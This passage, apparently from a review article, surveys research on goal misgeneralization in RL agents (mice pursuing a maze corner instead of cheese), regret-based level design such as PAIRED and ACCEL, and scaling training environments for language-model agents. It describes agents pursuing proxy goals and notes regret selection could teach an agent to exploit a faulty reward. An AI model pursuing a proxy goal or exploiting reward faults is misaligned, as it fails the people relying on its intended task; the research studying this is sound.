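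Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by using a weaker definition. They count an agent's behavior as consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally or wants to achieve it. A goal in this sense summarizes what the agent does and helps to predict what it will do next. This is useful because competent failures can be worse than random ones, as the agent with the misleading partner showed.

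Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the maze network mark the position of the cheese. When they raised a single value in one of these channels, out of 32,768 values at that point in the network, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They also replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, this changed the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes diverge in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

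The network therefore contains a target that researchers can move, not just a habit of going up and right. But moving this target gave them only partial control of the agent. The edited agent sometimes ignored its new target, just as the original sometimes ignored the cheese, and it was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several goals that depend on the situation, which is hard to reconcile with a single proxy goal replacing the intended one.

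Brown and Young's scores test the idea using only the agents' behavior, and the agents could have failed by choosing inconsistently. Their consistency does not rule out a simpler description, though. Brown and Young's own model treats an object's value as a measure of how similar the network judges it to be to the objects the agent trained on. A preference for crosses over red objects could therefore reflect which features the network detects most easily.

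## 2020 to 2025: choosing levels that expose a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues greatly improved agents' behavior by placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels, but they could do this only because they knew that the coin was otherwise always at the end of the level, which made reaching the end the proxy goal to rule out. Since 2020, researchers have tried to make agents more skillful with training methods that search for levels where the agent does badly compared with what is possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, tests whether these methods can also expose a wrong goal.

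### Why regret and not just a low score

Regret is again the best achievable return minus the policy's own. For a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$, with $V$ for the average return over many attempts,

$$\text{regret}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Take an agent that always runs right, in a game where the coin is worth 10 points:

| Level | Best possible return | The agent's return | Regret |
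|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin on a platform the agent runs past | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Coin sealed behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret picks out the level with the coin on the platform, although the formula doesn't refer to coins or to running right. A method that looked for low scores would be just as likely to choose the level with the sealed coin, from which no agent can learn anything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such a method in a maze game. For most settings, about 80% of the mazes it stored for training had no solution, compared with about 18% of the mazes from the ordinary generator. The agents trained this way failed even on ordinary mazes.

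Domain randomization, the standard approach, draws levels from a fixed distribution regardless of what the agent has learned, so the agent sees a coin on a platform only as often as the generator puts one there.

### A network that designs levels

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED that trains three networks together. One network designs levels. The other two play them: the protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is there for comparison. In their maze experiments, each round of training had four steps:

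1. The designer takes an empty grid and places the agent, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time.
2. Both agents play the finished maze several times.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training adjusts the designer and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

The designer gains nothing from an impossible maze because both agents score zero on it. The designer gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, because agents earn more for reaching the goal quickly. As the protagonist improves, the designer has to make harder mazes.

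If training reaches an equilibrium in which the protagonist can't improve, and the designer and antagonist can't do better even by changing together, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Decision theorists call this a *minimax regret* policy. Dennis and colleagues also proved that when outcomes divide clearly into success and failure, and a single policy can succeed on every solvable level, a minimax regret policy does too.

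On test mazes designed by a person, PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained on randomly placed obstacles never solved either. Agents trained on levels designed only to minimize their score solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved Maze.

PAIRED's weak point is its designer, a network that has to learn a difficult task itself. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) ran PAIRED on a car-racing game and found that the designer exploited the antagonist's particular strengths. The protagonist drove badly even on simple tracks, and the tracks became simpler as training went on.

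### Replaying and editing levels

Another approach keeps the ordinary level generator but chooses which levels the agent should play again. In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) scored each level after every episode by how wrong the network's predictions of future reward had been. They reasoned that these predictions are steady on levels the agent has mastered or always fails, so large errors should point to levels at the edge of its ability.

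The probability of replaying level $i$ is

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)},$$

where $\text{rank}_i$ is the level's place when the scores are sorted from highest to lowest, $c$ is the number of episodes so far and $C_i$ is the episode in which the agent last played the level. The part with $\rho$ brings back levels that the agent hasn't played for a while, since their scores may be out of date. The best setting on Procgen was 0.1 for both $\rho$ and $\beta$. At that setting, the level with the highest score gets about 90% of the replays, until practice lowers its score and another level takes its place.

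With 200 training levels per Procgen game, this method raised the average score on new levels by 28% compared with picking levels at random. Combined with the data-augmentation method UCB-DrAC, it raised the score by 76%. Used alone, it raised the BigFish score from 3.7 to 10.9 but made almost no difference in Maze and Heist. In a hard set of MiniGrid mazes, agents trained on 6,000 levels chosen this way did better on new levels than agents trained on levels drawn at random from all of the roughly 4 billion available. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the same replay rule.

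The original method scored levels by prediction error, which isn't the same as regret, and it had no theory behind it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues replaced the score with an estimate of regret, such as the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level minus the return it now expects. They also stopped the agent from learning on new random levels. The agent still plays these levels so that the program can score them, but it learns only from replays.

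Their theory supports the second change, although it sounds wasteful. Suppose the agent learns from replayed levels a fraction $p$ of the time and from random levels otherwise, and let $D$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within $2(1-p)D$ of the minimum. If the agent learns from random levels half the time, this margin equals $D$, so the bound guarantees nothing. The margin falls to zero if the agent learns only from replayed levels.

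In the car-racing game, the researchers tested agents on 20 tracks modeled on Formula 1 circuits, which the training generator could not produce. The robust version did significantly better than the original, although it learned from half as much driving. The researchers note that they did not prove whether training reaches an equilibrium, and that the method depends entirely on the levels the generator proposes.

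That dependence becomes a problem as the agent improves, because fewer random levels still challenge it. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with ACCEL, which edits levels as well as replaying them. In the maze experiments, ACCEL starts with empty rooms. After the agent has trained on a stored level, it makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding a wall or moving the goal, and keeps the new version if the agent's estimated regret on it is high. This works if small edits usually change regret only a little, so that edited versions of a useful level tend to be useful too. After about 350 million timesteps, agents trained with ACCEL succeeded in nearly every attempt on a set of unfamiliar mazes. Agents trained with robust replay, the next best method, succeeded in less than 80% of attempts.

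All of these experiments measured skill. The goal could be anywhere in the training mazes from the start, so heading for a fixed place would not have worked as a proxy for reaching it.

### Two theorems about a wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. They call it distinguishing by a margin $C$ if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the intended goal. One such policy is enough because policies that are equally good for the proxy goal can differ on the intended goal. For example, a mouse whose proxy goal is to reach the corner of a maze could fetch the cheese afterward or stay in the corner, and both are equally good for the proxy goal.

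Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share among the levels the agent meets later. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. Real training never finds a perfect policy, so suppose it ends with one whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. This tolerance depends on the network, the algorithm and the amount of training, and nobody sets it directly.

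Their Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then some policy that perfectly pursues the proxy goal counts as near-optimal in training, yet loses more than $\beta C$ on the later levels. The proof constructs such a policy. It follows the proxy goal everywhere, and on distinguishing levels it does so in the way that costs the most reward. On the other levels, it earns as much as the best policy. It can lose at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is

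$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) \le \alpha \cdot 1 \le \varepsilon.$$

On the later levels, the same policy loses more than $C$ in a fraction $\beta$ of cases. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1%, $\beta$ is 100% and $C$ is 0.5, the policy could score within 0.01 of perfect in training and still lose more than half a point on each later level.

The theorem shows only that this can happen, and training might still find a policy with the intended goal. If following the proxy lowers return by at least $C$ on every distinguishing level, a policy that follows the proxy is no longer near-optimal once $\alpha C$ exceeds $\varepsilon$.

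Theorem 2 concerns training that minimizes worst-case regret. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on every mix of levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level optimally, so the minimum is zero and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix. The share $\alpha$ doesn't appear in the result, because a policy that loses 0.5 on any level has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5, however rare that level is in the original distribution. The researchers also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every mix has a worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

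The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose that in some levels the agent has to choose between two doors with no clue as to which hides the reward. Guessing at random gives a regret of 0.5, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. An agent could therefore lose up to 0.5 on every distinguishing level without making its worst case any worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this to their bound and suggest that a refined rule, which also reduces regret in the remaining levels, could remove that term.

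### The number of levels and the share that distinguish

If each training level has a 1% chance of being distinguishing, the chance that a set of $N$ levels contains none is $(1-\alpha)^N = 0.99^N$. The last column of the table shows the most return an agent can lose per episode by following the proxy, averaged over the possible training sets, when returns lie between 0 and 1.

| Training levels | Chance of no distinguishing level | Expected number of distinguishing levels | Average reward lost by following the proxy |
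|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1 | at most 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 5 | at most 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | at most 0.01 |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 1,000 | at most 0.01 |

The number of levels matters a great deal at first. If the share $\alpha$ of levels that penalize the proxy goal is 1%, an agent trained on 100 levels has more than a one in three chance of never meeting one. A training set needs about $3/\alpha$ levels to have a 95% chance of including at least one, which is 300 levels for a share of 1% and 300,000 for a share of 0.001%. Adding levels beyond that point does not raise the average penalty, which depends only on $\alpha$, as in the earlier CoinRun calculation.

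More levels may still help by making exceptions harder to memorize. An agent that trains on 500 levels, five of them distinguishing, could memorize those five and follow the proxy everywhere else. With 100,000 levels and the same proportion, it would have to memorize 1,000. But handling the distinguishing levels correctly still raises its average return by at most 0.01, so it may never learn to do so if training stops before return is within 0.01 of its maximum.

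Choosing levels by regret instead changes how much of the agent's practice is on levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. If it raises that share from 1% to 50%, an agent that follows the proxy can lose up to half of the reward.

### Three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three games based on those of Langosco and colleagues. In each, a mouse moves through 13-by-13 mazes. The researchers trained agents on mixes of ordinary and distinguishing levels, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested the agents almost entirely on distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels agents trained with domain randomization needed to generalize as intended.

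| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels they did poorly on the intended goal but well on the proxy goal, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the game.

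The agents trained on many distinguishing levels, even when these were a small share of the levels they saw. Each training run in the two cheese games lasted 200 million timesteps, and domain randomization drew 256 new mazes every 32,768 timesteps, or about 1.6 million mazes in total. When 1% of the mazes were distinguishing, an agent in Cheese in the Corner trained on roughly 16,000 mazes with the cheese outside the corner, and it still learned to go to the corner.

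The regret-based methods were robust replay and ACCEL. Both need an estimate of the best possible return on each level, and the researchers compared two estimates: the highest return the agent had achieved so far, and the exact value, which a separate program calculated from the layout of the maze. In almost every case, the methods trained the agent on distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. In Cheese in the Corner, the agent learned the intended goal with all of the methods when 1% of generated levels were distinguishing, and with some of them at lower percentages.

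Agents trained using ACCEL with exact answers learned the intended goal in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. By the same kind of estimate, the generator produced only about 16 distinguishing mazes during a whole run in the cheese games at that share. In these experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one, but they could make more distinguishing mazes by changing the walls or the mouse's starting position in an existing one. In Cheese in the Corner, about 16 distinguishing mazes that ACCEL found and multiplied did more to correct the agent's goal than 16,000 that came up at random.

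In a test that placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one fixed maze, some agents trained with these methods failed to go for it in certain positions. Robust replay with estimated returns was generally the least reliable of the regret-based methods, and every method without exact answers failed once distinguishing levels were rare enough.

### How far the thresholds carry over

In two of the maze games, domain randomization needed about 10% of training levels to expose the wrong goal, far more than the 2% that changed most CoinRun agents. Langosco and colleagues didn't try a share below 2%, so a smaller one might have been enough in CoinRun. Part of the difference may be that an agent comes across a moved coin more easily than moved cheese.

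The thresholds also depend on how easy the proxy is to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately made the dish more conspicuous by showing it in six of the grids that make up the agent's view, while the cheese appeared in one. When the dish appeared in only one, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Making the dish more conspicuous made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

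Training for longer lowers the threshold a little, as expected from Theorem 1 if extra training shrinks $\varepsilon$. In the same game, with a share of 0.1%, agents trained by domain randomization gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past the usual 200 million timesteps. At lower shares, the benefit was small. Even after 1.5 billion timesteps, domain randomization did worse than most of the regret-based methods had done after 200 million.

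### When the regret estimate is wrong

ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests when it estimated the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent had achieved there, and even domain randomization did better. Ordinary levels in this game have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent that overvalues keys rarely opens several chests quickly in a distinguishing level, because there are few chests and it spends time collecting keys. Its highest return there stays low, so ACCEL underestimates the best possible return.

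Suppose an agent usually opens one chest in a level with three, and has never opened more. Its estimated regret is zero, although a good policy would open all three. In an ordinary level, it might usually open two chests and have a best result of three, so its estimated regret is one. The method then selects the ordinary level for more practice and neglects the one that would have corrected the agent's goal. When the regret-based methods used estimated returns, they did not increase the share of distinguishing levels in this game, although they did in the others. The researchers think that ACCEL's extra flexibility made things worse, because it could follow the misleading estimates further than replay could.

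The exact calculation avoided the problem by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in each level. This is practical in a small maze but not in most tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to find the best return, similar to the antagonist in PAIRED. But that network would also have to avoid learning the proxy goal. If both agents learned to put too much weight on keys, neither would outscore the other and the estimated regret would again be close to zero.

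### What the generator can make and the reward can judge

The results depend on training producing some distinguishing levels, because replay can only choose among levels that already exist. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests. This version gave the agent many distinguishing levels to train on, and it could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the generator made none.

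This solves only part of the problem, since someone had to decide that the edits could move the cheese. A designer who never thought of varying the coin's position would probably leave it fixed in both the generator and the editing program. Selecting levels by regret can find the ones that matter within a space of possible levels, but people still have to define that space. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues make a similar point about skill: their methods can't be expected to help if the features that vary in training don't match those that vary where the agent will be used.

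In another experiment with Cheese in the Corner, the researchers placed the cheese in the distinguishing levels only within a square region around the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained by domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the region, but some regret-based methods still learned the intended goal in some cases.

The other assumption is that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. The researchers acknowledge that it may not be, because designers are least likely to have considered rare situations. Regret-based selection could then do harm. If a rare level has a fault that gives 100 points for something useless, the best possible return there is very high, and so is the regret of an agent that behaves sensibly. The method would choose that level repeatedly until the agent learned to exploit the fault, whereas an agent trained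 by domain randomization might rarely encounter it. Theorem 2 would still hold, but for the reward as programmed, including its mistakes.

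## Since 2025: how many environments language-model agents need

A CoinRun agent starts with random weights and has to learn everything from the levels it plays. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so it can at least attempt most tasks that it can read. Researchers typically give it a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation or a coding exercise, and let it write several attempts. A popular method called GRPO then compares each attempt with the others. If the $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the basic version gives attempt $i$ the score

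$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Researchers can now add variety by generating more problems from one program, such as one that writes sorting problems, or by adding another program, such as one that writes Sudoku puzzles. Recent papers usually call each program an environment, and each can produce any number of problems, much as CoinRun's generator can produce any number of levels.

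*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* draws the line elsewhere. Besides trajectory scaling, which collects more attempts at the same tasks, it separates task scaling from environment scaling, which has to change the rules of interaction. Two environments $E$ and $E'$ count as different only if an agent could tell them apart by acting in them, which the paper measures with

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big).$$

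Here $z_{1:H}$ is the record of $H$ steps of observations, actions and feedback, and $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula takes the largest distance over all policies in the set $\Pi$. If the result is zero, the two programs produce the same distribution of records under every policy in $\Pi$, even if their code differs.

By this standard, a new CoinRun seed is a new task. A new type of puzzle is arguably also a new task if the model always reads a question and writes one answer. Many papers that count environments are counting puzzle types, and their results may not apply to agents that face unfamiliar tools or rules.

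### One, 4, 16 and 256 environments

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the effect of the number of environments. It uses 400 handwritten environments, each with a question template, a program that generates problems and a program that checks answers. The sources include programming competitions, mathematics, logic puzzles and classic algorithms. The model has to work out each answer in text, without running code.

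Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In the environment for integrals, the program generates a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. It then checks the model's answer by differentiating it, so the program never has to solve an integral.

Every environment has a difficulty setting that starts at zero and has no upper limit. A sorting problem has about three numbers at difficulty 0 and about 20 at difficulty 20. When the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the hardest level it has reached, the program adds a harder one. It also drops the easiest level once the range exceeds four, so that on most problems some attempts fail and others succeed.

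To measure generalization, the researchers set aside 50 environments at random and generated 50 problems from each, 2,500 in all. They chose 256 of the other 350 at random and built three smaller collections inside that set:

- The collection of one contains only multiplication.
- The collection of four adds division, sorting and a number game based on Euclid's algorithm.
- The collection of 16 adds 12 more, including finding the shortest path through a network and deciding whether a logical formula can be true.
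- The collection of 256 adds 240 more, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and integrals.

Zeng and colleagues trained four models separately on each collection with identical settings. One model had 7 billion parameters and had only been pretrained on text. The other three had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason step by step, two of them through reinforcement learning. For all four, each larger collection gave higher accuracy on the 50 held-out environments. The accuracies are plotted but not listed, so the size of each gain is unclear.

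The smallest collection had only one environment, multiplication, which never ran out of problems and got harder as the model improved. Each update used 128 problems, so after 400 updates a model had trained on about 51,000. With the smallest collection these were all multiplication problems, while with the largest about 200 came from each environment. Because the total number of problems was the same, the gain came from spreading them across more environments.

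The experiment used only one sequence of collections, so it can't separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of which ones were chosen. That sequence started with multiplication, which may be unusually narrow. A fairer test would draw many collections of each size and average the results, as Cobbe and colleagues did with CoinRun by generating new training sets for every run.

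Another reason for caution is that the held-out environments came from the same pool as the training environments, and some appear to have close relatives in the training set. For example, the test set includes SkyscraperPuzzle and CountdownClose, and the 256 training environments include SkyscraperSumPuzzle and CountdownEqual. If a held-out environment has one such relative among the other 350 environments, a random set of 256 contains it 73% of the time and a random set of 16 less than 5% of the time. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better chance of including a near match. This is what one would expect from the bound derived by Hidaoui and colleagues, which depends on the distance to the nearest training task.

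The difficulty of the problems mattered as well as the number of environments. After 400 updates on the 256 environments, the hardest level the models had reached ranged from 0 to 12 depending on the environment, so in some environments they had not yet mastered the simplest problems. All four models did worse when they trained on the same 256 environments with difficulty drawn evenly from 0 to 20 throughout, a range that covered every level the adaptive version had reached.

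### Four hundred environments or more of the old data

Zeng and colleagues then trained on all 400 environments, starting from one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models. That model had already been trained for more than 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logic and other subjects, and had stopped improving. They measured progress on six outside benchmarks, four in mathematics and one each in coding and logical reasoning.

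| Further training | Processor time | Average gain on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 400 new environments | about 1,100 hours | 3.37 points |
| The original problems | 3,600 hours | 0.49 points |

This result is good evidence that the model could still improve, but no longer by training on the old data. It is weaker evidence that the number of new environments, 400, mattered, because they also differed from the old data in content and in how their difficulty adapted, and the old data was already varied. Training on 100 of the new environments might have worked as well.

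In a second comparison, the researchers started from a model with no earlier reinforcement learning and trained it on either the 400 environments or DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 hard mathematics problems. After the same number of updates, the model trained on the environments scored about 2 points higher on average. Its advantage was clearest outside mathematics, which is unsurprising because the other model trained only on mathematics problems. But it also scored higher on most of the mathematics benchmarks, although none of the environments imitates a benchmark.

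### The same number of problems from more environments

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of environments while keeping the number of problems fixed. One group of models trained on 20,000 generated problems from a single environment, in which the model writes a program from examples of its input and output. The other group trained on 5,000 problems from each of four environments: the same one and three others, in which the model predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or finds an input that makes a program fail a test.

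Training on four environments gave significantly better results on two mathematics benchmarks, which were unlike any of the training problems. On new coding problems, the models trained on four environments were slightly less likely to succeed in a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. They also avoided the other group's pattern of improving on easy coding problems while getting worse on medium ones.

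Increasing the training set from 25,000 to 81,000 real coding-contest problems did not raise scores proportionally, and progress leveled off early with both sets. In both the Qwen and Llama families, models trained on the 20,000 problems from four environments scored higher on the mathematics benchmarks than models trained on the 25,000 real problems.

This design is better controlled than a comparison between datasets of different sizes, but the mixture may not explain the result. Predicting a program's output requires careful step-by-step calculation, so training on that task alone might help with mathematics. To show that the mixture was responsible, the researchers would also have to train on 20,000 problems from each of the other three environments separately.

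Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, tried more steps. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on up to ten optimization problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities or packing the most valuable items into a knapsack. The reward rises with the quality of the solution. They then averaged the model's scores on five outside benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, science and following instructions:

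| Training tasks | Average score on outside benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4 |
| 1 (shortest route) | 51.5 to 52.9 |
| 3 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 52.9 |
| 7 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 53.6 |

The range for one task covers six runs that differed in the mix of easy and hard problems and in the order of training.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, three tasks brought 2.6 points of the total gain of 3.2, and one well-arranged task brought 2.5. Going from three tasks to ten added 0.6 points, less than the full point that the ten-task model gained from a better order of training. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that task diversity drives generalization more than the quantity of data. Li and colleagues base that conclusion on the ten-task model having less than a third as much data per task as the three-task model. Scores on individual benchmarks rose and fell as tasks were added.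 On the science benchmark, the seven-task model scored 1.5 points below the others, a difference of three questions out of 198.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they used different kinds of tests. Zeng and colleagues tested their models on 50 other puzzle types from the same collection, where an additional training environment can teach directly useful skills. Li and colleagues' benchmarks have little to do with optimization, so the training may mostly have taught general habits, such as checking an answer against the conditions in the question. A model could learn those from one task.

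### Environments with their own tools and rules

Agents that use software face more kinds of variation. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) had language models write 191 simulated systems, each with its own database and rules, and with about 19 tools on average. An agent might have to change a customer's order, for example, and a set of small programs then checks whether the database ended up in the right state. One language model tested each system by sending it requests, and another inspected the results. The researchers discarded any system that behaved as expected in less than 85% of cases. Each environment cost about a dollar on average. Zeng and colleagues had written all 400 of their puzzle environments themselves because they found that language models could not yet write good ones without human help.

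*EnvScaler* measured performance against the number of environments, but for supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy recordings of a stronger model at work. The models were trained on subsets of 140 environments, and their scores on two tool-use benchmarks rose fastest between 0 and 20 environments and kept rising more slowly after that.

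Fewer environments also meant fewer recordings, so this curve reflects both the number of environments and the amount of data. The steepest part, from 0 to 20 environments, starts from a model with no fine-tuning, so it includes whatever a model would gain from any training of this kind, even in one environment.

Reinforcement learning on the remaining 51 environments brought a further gain. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 25.4 on one of the benchmarks before training, 34.9 after fine-tuning and 38.0 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning raised its score only to 29.4.

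In another test, the researchers ranked their environments by similarity to those in a benchmark, then fine-tuned one model on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. The two did almost equally well, which seems to contradict the idea that a training environment helps only if it is close to the test. But the ranking was based on descriptions of each environment's topic and tools. Booking a flight and managing a warehouse look quite different by that measure, yet both require an agent to look up a record, check a rule and then change something.

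Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used five environments that differ much more. WebShop is a simulated online store, and SearchQA has the agent answer questions with a search engine. TextCraft is about crafting items from Minecraft, ALFWorld about household chores, and BabyAI about moving through a grid world. The researchers trained a model on one environment at a time and tested it on all five. These are the scores for the model with 7 billion parameters:

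| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training in one environment raised the agent's score there by an average of 41 points and its scores in the other four by an average of 3.4. Five of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments fell. An agent trained on SearchQA learned to pick out the important details for a search, and its WebShop score rose by 18 points. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score by almost two-thirds. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers think the agent came to depend on the list, which the other environments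 don't provide.

A second training environment could raise or lower an agent's scores on environments it hadn't trained on. An agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but after further training on BabyAI it scored 23.0, less than the original model. The order of training also mattered. Agents trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than agents trained in the reverse order. Effects this large between particular environments would hide any general benefit of adding a second one, so an experiment with so few environments can't measure the typical effect of adding another.

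### What pretraining changes

Before any reinforcement learning, the model already scored 67 on BabyAI and between 27 and 34 on the other environments (first row of Xi and colleagues' table). A game-playing agent with random weights would start close to zero in most of them. Reinforcement learning in a new environment can therefore build on skills the model already has, and a single environment may be enough to make it use those skills more reliably.

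*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in small fictional worlds generated by fixed rules rather than a language model. Each world consists of short articles about invented people and their families and friends. The agent has to search the articles to answer questions such as who is the sister of the friend of someone's parent. After training on about 55,000 of these questions, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 44 to 64 on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions about real Wikipedia articles, and from 16 to 35 on FRAMES, a harder benchmark. Three other models also improved on all six benchmarks tested.

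All the training questions came from one generator and shared no facts with the benchmarks, so variety in the text can't explain the improvement. The models could already read ordinary articles, but they apparently needed to learn to break a question into steps and search for one fact at a time, which they practiced in the fictional worlds.

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 text versions of games and tested it on held-out seeds, the standard test of the Procgen era. The model improved on these seeds in all six categories of games. Training lasted only 100 updates, each using 32 groups of 32 episodes. If each group started from one level, as is usual, the model trained on about 3,200 levels, or 32 per game. Procgen agents do poorly on most games after training on so few levels. But the improvement doesn't show that 32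 levels per game were enough for the model to score as well on new seeds as on familiar ones.

The same model then scored 63.5% on Reasoning Gym, a set of generated reasoning problems, outperforming the original model and versions trained on mathematics or code. This comparison is between kinds of training data, so it doesn't show how the result would change with 10 or 300 games.

None of these experiments also trained an unpretrained network on the same environments, so they can't measure how much pretraining reduces the number of environments needed. The benefit of pretraining also depends on the model. When *EnvScaler* skipped the fine-tuning stage and used only reinforcement learning, a model with 8 billion parameters gained 8.7 points on a tool-use benchmark, while one with 1.7 billion gained 2.4 from the same environments. The paper suggests that small models explore too poorly to find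 good strategies.

Pretraining can also let a model avoid learning the skill, because a model that remembers Wikipedia can answer some questions without searching properly. Kabra and colleagues trained models either in fictional worlds or on an equal number of real Wikipedia questions. They then tested the models on SynthWorlds, a benchmark with two matching sets of questions, one about real facts and one about invented ones. Training on real questions widened the gap between the models' scores on the real set and their lower scores on the invented set, while training in fictional worlds closed it. Real questions did give better results on benchmarks built from the same period of Wikipedia, where memory helps. Even an unlimited supply of real questions might not teach models to search properly if they can keep earning the reward from memory.

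### No sign of a threshold, but few places to look

None of these experiments found a number of environments at which a model suddenly began to generalize. This is weak evidence against a threshold, because the experiments tried so few numbers. Zeng and colleagues tried four, the last two being 16 and 256, so they could not have distinguished a sharp change at 50 environments from a gradual rise between 16 and 256. Sancaktar and colleagues only compared training on one environment with training on four. Li and colleagues tried six numbers, including zero, but the differences between three tasks and ten are about as small as the effects of other training choices.

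The *EnvScaler* and *Forge* results both rise fastest at the beginning, but both start from a model without the training being tested, so the early gains may come partly from the training itself rather than from variety. A test of variety should start from one environment and be repeated with different starting environments, since the first may be as narrow as multiplication or as useful as the fictional worlds.

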